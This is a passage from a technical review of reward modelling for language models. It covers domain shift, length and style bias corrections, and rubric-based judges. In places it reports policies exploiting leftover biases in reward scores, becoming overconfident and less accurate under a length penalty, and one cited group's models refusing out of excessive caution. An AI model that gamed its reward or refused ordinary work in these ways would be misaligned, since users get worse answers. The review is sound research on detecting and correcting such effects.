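| 400,000 | Pretrained network frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM's gains were larger on the two unfamiliar datasets than on the source dataset, as the drift explanation predicts. Training only a new scoring layer on a frozen network gave the worst results on every dataset, so the pretrained features were not enough by themselves. Adapting them without losing too much of what the network learned in pretraining seems to help.

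A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with GRM on 40,000 pairs averaged 78.3% on RewardBench, compared with 76.3% after ordinary training on 400,000 pairs. Much of GRM's advantage over ordinary training on 40,000 pairs came from reasoning questions, where scores ranged from 43.6% to 82.5% depending on the method, so the 78.3% average may not be very stable.

The gains did not carry over well to other experiments. Wu and Choudhury used the same kind of text loss as a baseline. This baseline lowered accuracy slightly when the language or style of the text changed, and by about 10 points when the model had only ten labelled examples. It helped only when the model moved from judging parts of essays to judging whole ones.

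### Making two domains look alike

Wu and Choudhury's own method, DIAL, uses prompts and answers from the target domain but no labels. It adds two output layers to the language model. One produces the reward and learns from source preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which they call the source loss. The other, the critic, gives each answer a number and learns to make the average number for source answers as much higher as possible than the average for target answers:

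domain loss = average critic score on source − average critic score on target

The language model then updates its representations to reduce this difference, and training alternates between the critic and the language model. A penalty limits how steeply the critic's scores can change, so the largest difference it can achieve approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the source representations would have to move to match the target ones. For example, if the source answers were at 0 and 1 on a line and the target answers at 5 and 6, the distance would be 5. If the distance were zero, the critic could not distinguish the two domains.

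The table compares DIAL with training on source labels alone and training on target labels. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last row gives the rank correlation with human scores. The last column shows how much of the gap between the other two methods DIAL closed.

| Change from source to target | Source labels | DIAL | Target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 | All |
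| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 57% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Parts of student essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

In the first three settings, the target's preferences were the same as the source's. Wu and Choudhury translated or rewrote Reddit answers and kept the original votes, and they drew the ten safety examples from the dataset they were testing on. The essays required a different judgement, since a whole essay can fail even if its thesis and evidence are each good. DIAL helped least on the essays, where the text loss did about as well, at 0.562.

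The theory behind DIAL depends on the same condition. Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains and K limits how quickly the reward can change. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies in both domains. Suppose two audiences read identical prompts and answers but always vote the opposite way. W is zero, so the formula promises equal errors, yet a judge that is right 80% of the time for the first audience is right only 20% of the time for the second.

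Matching the domains can also go wrong even when they share a standard. In one test, the model had to pick the item that didn't belong in a list of foods, such as an apple among desserts. Guessing would score 20%. Training on one kind of food and testing on another gave 31.8% accuracy, and DIAL raised this to 55.9%. But Wu and Choudhury describe a case where DIAL could fail. If the source lists contain fruit and one vegetable, and the target lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the model can match fruit to vegetables and keep the rule "not fruit". The two sets of representations would then overlap, but the rule would still be wrong for the target lists.

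### Practising on many domains

Another approach trains the reward model on several domains in a way that rehearses the move to a new one. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, used meta-learning, which has two levels of training. At the inner level, a policy learns from example answers in one domain, and the reward model decides how much each example counts:

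inner loss = −exp( r(x, y) / β ) · log π(y)

The outer level of training updates the reward model so that the resulting policy gives higher probability to the preferred answers in that domain's preference pairs, and this process repeats across domains. In a new domain, the trained reward model weights the example answers, and the policy learns from the weighted answers without any preference pairs.

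A larger β makes the weights more even. If two answers' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one counts about 22,000 times as much when β is 0.1, but only 1.13 times as much when β is 8. Jia found that larger values improved preference accuracy, probably because the policy could learn from more than a few examples.

Jia tested the method on 22 held-out domains (four types of Amazon review and 18 Reddit communities). In the Reddit test, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the answers users had preferred. The average win rate across the 18 communities was 55% after supervised fine-tuning, 57% after DPO on the other communities' preferences, 60% with PPO using target-domain examples, and 67% with meta-learning.

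The gain is large, but the policies had already seen example answers from the target communities. In Karouzos and colleagues' news-summary experiments, such examples alone improved win rates by about as much as preference tuning did. All 18 communities also use Reddit's voting system, so the result is better evidence about new topics than about new genres or annotators.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

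Accuracy on a new dataset also depends on the type of reward model. Lin and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models, which have a separate scoring layer. They trained both kinds on the same data, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On the source datasets, both averaged about 77% accuracy. On five other datasets for each source, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. Across the study's five shifted settings, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most.

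The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording. If the hidden representations stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's reward for a new answer in proportion to

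h(new answer) · ( h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer) )

Training an explicit reward model on a pair of answers raises a new answer's score if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of particular tokens, so making one phrase more likely can make a paraphrase less likely. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When they paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones had learned the original phrases and fell to about 2%, almost always preferring the answer that disagreed.

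But when models were trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, implicit rewards did about as well as explicit ones, or better. Lin and colleagues' datasets differed in wording, topics and annotators at once, so sensitivity to wording could explain much of the implicit reward's disadvantage in their tests.

Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new networks, although they could not produce a single correct route.

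### How much the repairs recover

Using an explicit reward instead of an implicit one recovers about 3 points, but the explicit models in Lin and colleagues' study still scored about 10 points lower on unfamiliar datasets than on their own. ANCHOR closed 14% of the gap to models trained on target labels. DIAL closed all of the gap between languages and 14% of the gap between parts of essays and whole essays. The studies of GRM and meta-learning did not include a comparison with models trained on target labels, so their gains can't be expressed as a share of the gap.

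The methods worked best when the text changed but the preferences stayed the same, and much less well when a new dataset brought new annotators or a new task. This suggests that the loss comes partly from training faults and partly from differences in what the labels reward. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and different amounts of information about the target dataset.

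### What accuracy on another dataset measures

A reward model can lose accuracy on a new dataset even when its judgement of quality transfers perfectly, because the new dataset's labels have their own quirks. In PRISM, for example, an answer's rating is linked to which model wrote it. Suppose that labels follow such a quirk in 20% of pairs, regardless of quality, and follow quality in the other 80%. A reward model that judges quality perfectly would agree with the labels on that 80% and on about half of the other 20%, for an accuracy of 90%. A model trained on the new dataset could also learn the quirk and approach 100%. The 10-point difference would look like a typical transfer loss.

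Quirks that datasets share can instead raise a model's accuracy on a new one. In the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56–59% of pairs, compared with only 34–43% in the three harmlessness datasets. A model that learned to favour longer answers from one helpfulness dataset would therefore do better on the other two, and favouring shorter answers would help in the same way across the harmlessness datasets. On Anthropic Helpful, always picking the longer answer would score about 59%, slightly more than the 58.4% Qwen scored after training on HelpSteer3's original labels.

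Datasets also differ in how they were labelled. People labelled HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so accuracy on UltraFeedback measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

Having HelpSteer3's annotators label 1,000 pairs from Anthropic Helpful, following their usual instructions, would help separate these causes. That sample would be large enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about three points. If a model trained on HelpSteer3 matched the new labels much more often than the original ones, the preferences it learned would have transferred to the new dataset, and the two groups of annotators would just have different preferences. If it matched neither set of labels well, even though the annotators within each group agreed well with each other, the training would be at fault. The sample should include enough pairs with equally long responses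 to show whether the model was relying on length.

Researchers could test drift at the same time by training models on HelpSteer3's original labels with and without ANCHOR's penalty. If the penalty improved agreement with HelpSteer3's annotators more on the new pairs than on HelpSteer3 itself, that would be good evidence that drift had made the model worse at applying the annotators' standard to new data.

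## What happens when length and style bias are removed

If a reward model overrates long answers, developers can try to remove the effect of length from its scores. For this to help in a new genre, the model must also have learned something about quality, and the correction must leave that intact. Some corrections seem to do this, but others damage the policy despite passing the usual tests.

### Three kinds of correction

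A length penalty charges the policy for every token it writes:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · (tokens in y) / 100

If λ is 4, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs a reward model score 2 points higher to tie with it. Developers choose λ themselves, so the penalty may be larger or smaller than the reward model's bias toward length.

Another approach estimates that amount first. A regression on a fixed set of scored answers gives g, the number of points by which the score rises with each unit of a feature φ, and the correction subtracts this effect:

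corrected reward = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

The feature can be length or something like the number of headings. Some versions fit a curve instead of a straight line. Fein and colleagues make a similar correction inside the reward model. They compute the average difference between its hidden representations of long and short correct answers to the same questions. They then remove this "length direction" from the representation of every new answer.

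The remaining approach splits the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + r_length(x, y)

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes that the length part of the reward is proportional to the answer's length. ODIN, a method from 2024, learns both parts with separate output layers, or heads. It trains one head to correlate with length and the other not to, and developers discard the length head before they train a policy. A later method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both heads and, according to *CoLD* (2025), recombines them depending on the request.

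The right strength for a length correction is hard to find. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that a length penalty and Park and colleagues' change to the DPO loss shortened answers only a little over repeated rounds of DPO. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that a correction can also be too strong. The researchers trained a policy on mathematics using another model's scores, after subtracting an estimated length effect at four strengths, from none to full. With no correction, the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. At the two middle strengths, their length changed by −4.2% and +12.8%, and with the full correction they became 33.6% longer. The policy exploited any dependence on length left in the scores, whether it favored shorter or longer answers.

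### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that reduces one surface feature but shifts the policy towards another, and leaves the true quality of its answers the same or worse.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus a length penalty, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting, using different random seeds and 600 steps per run. They then gave the trained models 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and asked them to state how likely each answer was to be right. They also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and checked whether the models gave up correct answers when a user pushed back.

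| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Open-ended accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers given up after pushback (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

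Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one, so at 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. Its size is uncertain, because the 95% interval for open-ended accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within or close to the noise.

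Most of the growth in overconfidence under the length penalty came from lost accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the extra 19 points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words. Dropping hedges would explain why the policy sounded surer, but not why it got more facts wrong.

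The researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the penalised policies' answers. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy too, but they think refusals are an unlikely explanation. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Earlier work by another group, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, suggests the same. The group applied a length penalty while training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO. The models' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was a tendency to refuse out of excessive caution. The group did not measure whether models trained without the penalty refused less.

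### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by testing whether the scores still correlate with length and whether pairwise accuracy has dropped. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't use any such test to reliably distinguish a bias that was removed from one that moved elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. What a policy learns depends partly on what it tended to write before training, and a fixed set of answers doesn't contain that information.

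Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and readers care only about accuracy. A correction then removes length from the score. The three traits are unrelated in the test set, so the corrected score no longer depends on length there, and its relationship to confidence and accuracy looks the same as before.

Two developers then use this reward to train different policies. In the first policy's answers, length has nothing to do with confidence, and longer answers are slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.2). In the second policy's answers, longer answers contain more hedging (a correlation of −0.5 with confidence) and are slightly more accurate (+0.2). If the features follow normal distributions, removing length from the reward changes the average of each other feature by

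change = −(its correlation with length) / β

where β is the price of moving away from the starting policy. With β at 1, the first policy's accuracy ends up 0.2 higher than it would have been without the correction, and its confidence is the same. The second policy becomes 0.5 more confident and 0.2 less accurate. Both developers saw identical test scores.

The reward for confidence stayed the same in this example. Before the correction, the reward for length had pushed the second policy towards long, hedged answers, which partly offset the effect of the reward for confidence. "Relocation" can therefore simply mean that removing one bias exposes another that it had been offsetting. If so, other methods that make answers shorter could have the same side effect.

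Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the outcomes can be distinguished by comparing answers from a policy trained with the correction and one trained without it. The comparison has to measure true quality and every surface feature of concern, because an unmeasured feature could still have changed.

The first proof shows that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on a test set that differs from the starting policy's own answers. If developers test on those answers and know β, they can reweight them to predict what the trained policy will write, although the prediction is poor for answers the starting policy rarely gave. Fixed tests also have some value. In an experiment the researchers cite, the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO.

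### How closely surface features are linked

The argument assumes that surface features are correlated, so that changing one can change another. Lamparth and colleagues checked this for length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post.

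In the GRPO experiment, a length penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave way to pushback, although the correlation between length and sycophancy in existing answers suggested it would make the policy more sycophantic. Endorsing someone's conduct and abandoning a correct answer may be different behaviors, and the starting model already gave way so often that there was little room for an increase. Still, the correlation was not enough to predict the effect of training.

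### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections that other papers reported as successful. One fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it. The other, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the correction.

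Subtracting the curve cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Only this second correlation affects which answer wins, because the reward model is only used to compare answers to the same prompt.

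The next table gives length-controlled win rates against the answers that the uncorrected reward model picked, so 50% means the correction made no difference.

| Reward model | Curve subtracted | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 |

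Removing the direction helped four of the five reward models, most of all DeBERTa, an older model with a strong preference for long answers. Both corrections made AllenAI's model worse. On school mathematics problems, subtracting the curve lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. On the same problems, removing the direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and hardly changed the other models' accuracy. These effects are mostly small, but the same correction can clearly help one reward model and harm another.

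### Evidence in 30 published papers

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and concluded that none reported enough to show that its method removed one bias without shifting the policy towards another.

- In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-test above.
- Twelve more found that the corrected policy improved, but did not measure enough other surface features to rule out a shift.
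- The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

No paper in the survey measured how confident the trained policy had become, although a length penalty is likely to affect that.

This finding is mostly about missing measurements, so it doesn't show that most corrections fail. The count of five failures also depends on how Lamparth and colleagues read mixed results. They include Park and colleagues' corrected DPO because its win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Park and colleagues considered that drop statistically insignificant, and their main comparison, at equal average length, favoured the correction. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the drop is significant and object that the main comparison is between runs with different values of β.

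### When length is part of quality

Some answers need to be long. Suppose readers value an explanation at one point per useful fact, and each fact takes 20 words. A regression on length will estimate that each word is worth 0.05 points. Subtracting 0.05 points per word gives an answer with five facts in 100 words the same score as one with two facts in 40 words. The correction removes everything readers valued, because a regression on length can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of padding.

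In 2025, Bu and colleagues tested several corrections on WebGPT's questions, which call for long answers. They trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward, which averaged 261 tokens. The figures below are from the summary by Lamparth and colleagues.

| Correction | Average length (tokens) | Corrected policy preferred (%) | Uncorrected policy preferred (%) |
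|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs balanced by length | 125 | 25 | 45 |
| Two heads, length head discarded (ODIN) | 206 | 28 | 31 |
| Two heads, length weighted by request (ALBM) | 228 | 37 | 28 |

GPT-4o may be biased toward longer answers, which would explain the order of the three rows, but that bias can't explain why ALBM beat a policy that produced even longer answers. Balancing the pairs and discarding the length head also more than doubled the reward model's errors on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer. The length signal was evidently worth keeping for some requests, although each result seems to come from a single training run.

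Fein and colleagues avoid some of this problem by trying to remove the effect of length only when correctness is the same, so that a concise wrong answer never beats a longer correct one. This suits school mathematics, where a short solution can be complete. It is harder to apply to a story or a legal analysis, because lengthening either very much changes its content.

A correction for length or style bias can be specific to a domain. For example, a length penalty tuned on chat, where many long answers are padded, could teach a policy to leave steps out of a technical explanation.

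### Corrections that helped on new data

The broadest recent test of a correction on unfamiliar data is by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*. They used one collection of preference pairs to learn how a reward model represents features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, they found a direction C in its hidden representations and changed only the weights u of the final scoring layer:

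new u = u − λ · (u · C / C · C) · C

λ was the largest value that kept the drop in accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection within a set limit. On a new dataset, the method picks the features that most influence the scores and applies the corresponding edits. It needs the new answers but no preference labels.

The version that combines several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. The average rose by 18.0 points on Arena votes in which style conflicted with the visitor's choice, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for bias. Retraining the reward models with either of two other methods helped less on average.

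Average accuracy on Arena votes rose from about 33% to 51%, but a judge that ignored style and guessed would score 50%. The edits stopped the models from following style, but there was little sign that the models were judging quality instead on these pairs. RM-Bench gives better evidence that they can, since 60.8% is well above chance. However, a reward model that had begun to penalise attractive formatting would also do well on tests where style is always misleading.

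Liu and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO on one of the edited reward models. In ratings by a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the resulting answers had less unnecessary length and less sycophancy than answers from policies trained with the original reward, but were about equal in quality.

Removing the bias towards confidence seems to have left reward models with a useful preference between direct and hedged answers. Fein and colleagues found that their corrected models preferred a direct answer when they had ranked the answers correctly, and a hedged one when they had not. The correction also worked on data it had not been fitted to. It did not work for sycophancy or for a preference for the style of particular language models, neither of which a single direction could capture.

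Other corrections have improved policies substantially. Robust reward model training (RRM, 2025) adds pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt, and labels that answer as the worse one. Length and formatting can't explain these labels, because either answer may be the longer or tidier one. Lamparth and colleagues report that the method raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% while making its answers shorter. However, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell by about four points. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) corrected for several features at once and also improved reward models on unseen data.

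In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

These are good results for chat and reasoning, but they don't cover the harder case, in which developers correct a reward model with feedback from one genre and then use it in another, such as fiction or advertising.

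### What a convincing test would report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the answers a policy writes after training, or at least those a reward model selects. Researchers should compare the results with and without the correction, and report correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can affect each differently.

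Studies should also report the spread of the reward scores. Halving every score leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A policy trained on a corrected reward might then write shorter answers only because the correction shrank all the scores.

Testing the correction at several strengths would help explain a failure. If a partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If every strength makes the answers worse, the correction is probably removing something readers value.

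To show that a quality criterion transfers, researchers would also have to fit the correction on the source domain alone, then test the policy in a genre where nobody had given feedback. Readers who know that genre could compare stories by the corrected and uncorrected policies, with half the pairs matched for length and the rest left as written. If readers preferred the corrected policy's stories in the matched pairs, that policy would have learned something about stories beyond their length. If they preferred them only in the unmatched pairs, the correction would mainly have brought the stories closer to the length readers wanted.

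## Judges that state their criteria

A length penalty applies one rule to every request, although a story and a chat answer may need very different lengths. A judge could adapt to each request by first writing down what a good answer needs. Pretraining has probably taught it that a slogan should be short and a contract complete, so it might find a suitable standard in a genre where nobody has given feedback. A judge that gives only a score may have learned the same things, but its training doesn't make it spell out a standard.

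### How written criteria become a reward

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison of the answers, and ends by choosing one. To train one with reinforcement learning, developers have it write several comparisons of the same pair. Each comparison earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning in it. Training then makes comparisons that earn 1 more likely.

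A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller checks. An expert or a language model lists what a good answer to one prompt must do, usually as yes-or-no questions, and a language model then checks an answer against each item. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline method in which the judge writes its own rubric from the prompt alone. The judge identifies the task, sketches what a strong answer would cover, and turns this into four to seven questions.

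Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, convert the checks into a reward like this:

reward = items satisfied / items in the rubric − format penalty

The penalty is 1 if the answer breaks the format, for instance by exceeding 750 words, and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead weights each item and sorts the items into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls.

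Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, give an example in which a user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric has three questions:

1. Does the answer point out that the interest rate and the compounding frequency are missing?
2. Does it avoid calculating a figure from guessed values?
3. Does it ask the user for the missing information?

One answer asks for the rate and calculates nothing. It meets all three requirements, so it scores 3/3, or 1, under Goel and colleagues' formula. The other assumes a rate of 3% and calculates the savings. It scores 0 if it neither mentions the missing details nor asks for them. The missing rate greatly affects the result, since a lump sum of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%.

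A language model also wrote a rubric for this question that checked whether the arithmetic was right for whatever rate the answer assumed. Using that rubric, the judge rejected the first answer because it gave no figure and accepted the second.

### Following a preference in the prompt

To adapt to a new audience, a judge must use what the prompt reveals about it. *RMGAP*, released in May 2026, tests this with 1,097 cases in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each case, language models wrote four answers to one request, varying their formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each suited to only one of the answers. In a case about armed robbery, a prompt from someone drafting legal documents goes with a short, formal definition, while a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers goes with a long, chatty explanation.

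A default preference doesn't help in this test, because a judge that ranked the four answers in the same order for every prompt would be right on exactly one prompt in four. The test also includes two rewordings of each prompt and measures how often the ranking stays the same across all three versions.

| Judge | How it judges | Picks the right answer (%) | Same ranking for all three wordings (%) |
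|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar score | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of answering "yes" | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Writes a score from 1 to 10 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

The best of 24 reward models scored 49.27%. This is well above 25%, so the best judges do respond to a stated preference, but they still pick the wrong answer about half the time. Two models trained with DPO scored only 30% and 31%, although their rankings stayed the same across rewordings in 56% and 59% of cases. A judge with a strong default preference would produce roughly this pattern, because its rankings would be stable but depend little on what the user asked for.

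The consistency measure is strict enough to fail a judge that always picks the right answer but reorders the other three, so 16.3% may understate how consistent Qwen3-235B's choices are.

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a generative one with 235 billion. None of the 24 judges listed criteria before judging, so this result doesn't count against written criteria. It does show that a judge can use a stated preference without writing anything. The benchmark also has no independent readers. Language models wrote the answers and decided which prompt suited each one, and people inspected only a fifth of the cases.

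### Finding the differences that matter

A rubric based on the prompt alone may contain items that don't separate the two answers. If both recipes list every ingredient, an item about ingredients can't decide between them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, released in November, avoid this by having the judge start from the answers:

1. It lists up to six differences, with a quotation from each answer, and marks each difference as material or immaterial.
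2. It turns the material differences into two to five rules.
3. It compares the answers on each rule separately.
4. It weighs the results and picks an answer.

The judge first learned these steps from examples by a much larger model. When that model wrote the rules, it saw the prompt and the list of differences but not the full answers, which made it harder to invent rules that favoured a particular answer. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

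reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × share of the reference differences found

A correct verdict supported by three of four reference differences earns 0.75, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

The training pairs cover general conversation, science, mathematics, code and safety. The two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, cover mostly the same domains, so the results are weak evidence about new ones. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge from 84.2% to 86.1% on RewardBench and from 73.5% to 76.1% on RM-Bench, where style can be misleading. The scalar model ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench and 67.7% on RM-Bench. Policies trained with DPO on each judge's choices differed less. The RightDiff policy scored 56.4 on Arena-Hard, and one trained with a scalar Skywork model scored 55.1.

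The evaluation did not include creative writing, and the judge's instructions may suit it badly. Under them, style and wording matter only if the request calls for them or the content is otherwise identical. Creativity ranks last of six priorities, below factual accuracy, completeness and even concision. These rules make sense for a mathematics answer, but two poems on the same subject may differ mainly in their wording, and a judge that followed the rules closely could ignore the differences that readers care about.

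### Learning from human critiques

EnGRICH, released in October 2026, has broader training data and does include tests of writing. Of the 60,000 preference pairs that Li and colleagues used, 12,000 came with a human critique explaining the choice. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the points that a good comparison of two answers should cover, and then listed such points for the other 48,000 pairs. A second helper checked whether the judge's own critique covered each point correctly (m points), missed it (u) or got it wrong (e):

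critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives this score as a bonus only if its verdict is correct. If all its attempts at a pair fail, it receives the helpers' notes and tries once more. After training, it works without the helpers.

The human critiques cover general, coding, scientific and multilingual tasks, while the pairs without critiques include 6,000 pairs of stories from LitBench. Of the seven benchmarks used to test the judges, WQ-Arena is a better test of transfer than LitBench because its 1,959 comparisons of writing come from a source outside the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

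| Training | All seven, Qwen3-4B | All seven, Gemma-12B | WQ-Arena, Qwen3-4B | WQ-Arena, Gemma-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 | 59.6 |
| Rewards for verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 65.2 |

EnGRICH raised each judge's score on WQ-Arena by more than five points, while training that rewarded only the verdict produced less than half of that gain. This is the best evidence here that learning what to look for helps judges evaluate unfamiliar writing.

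Critiques of code and general answers may not have been enough on their own. When Li and colleagues rewarded critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with human explanations, Gemma scored 61.4% on WQ-Arena, no better than with verdict rewards alone. The gain appeared when the helpers also supplied points for the remaining pairs, which included the stories. Criteria from code and general answers may therefore have needed labelled examples of stories to become useful. Repeating the training without the stories would test this.

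### Training in one field and testing in another

Goel and colleagues trained models to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each published paper. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools, and its rubric items included full automation and a rule for when to stop editing. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. A plan got credit for an item only if the relevant part also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

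The model trained on medical papers improved on the untrained model by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in eight other subjects. It also beat the model trained on preprints on the preprint goals. Three leading language models scored the results using rubrics from the target field.

This is good evidence that the policy learned something useful across topics. But the genre was always a research plan, and the seven guidelines were the same in every field, so it may have learned mainly to write more thorough plans. Each new field also needed rubrics drawn from its own papers. Human experts checked only the machine-learning model on machine-learning goals. They preferred its plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but judged them more feasible in only 36%. The language models' verdicts agreed only weakly with the experts' (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance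 agreement and 1 is perfect).

Checking criteria is a separate skill from choosing them, and it also seems to transfer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model to decide whether science answers met given criteria. Without having seen any medical labels, the model scored 0.718 on medical rubrics in macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. A version trained on medicine did better.

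Policies tend to improve more on subjects close to the one they were trained on. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), training on rubrics drawn from scientific documents helped most on difficult science questions and less on mathematics.

Rubrics can also teach a policy to include too much, as a length-biased reward can, because the policy earns a reward for each requirement it meets. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven outside benchmarks by 6.4 points but lowered its score by 2.6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions marked without a rubric. On the main task, the model met more of the listed requirements, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A modified rubric method brought that score back up to 36.8.

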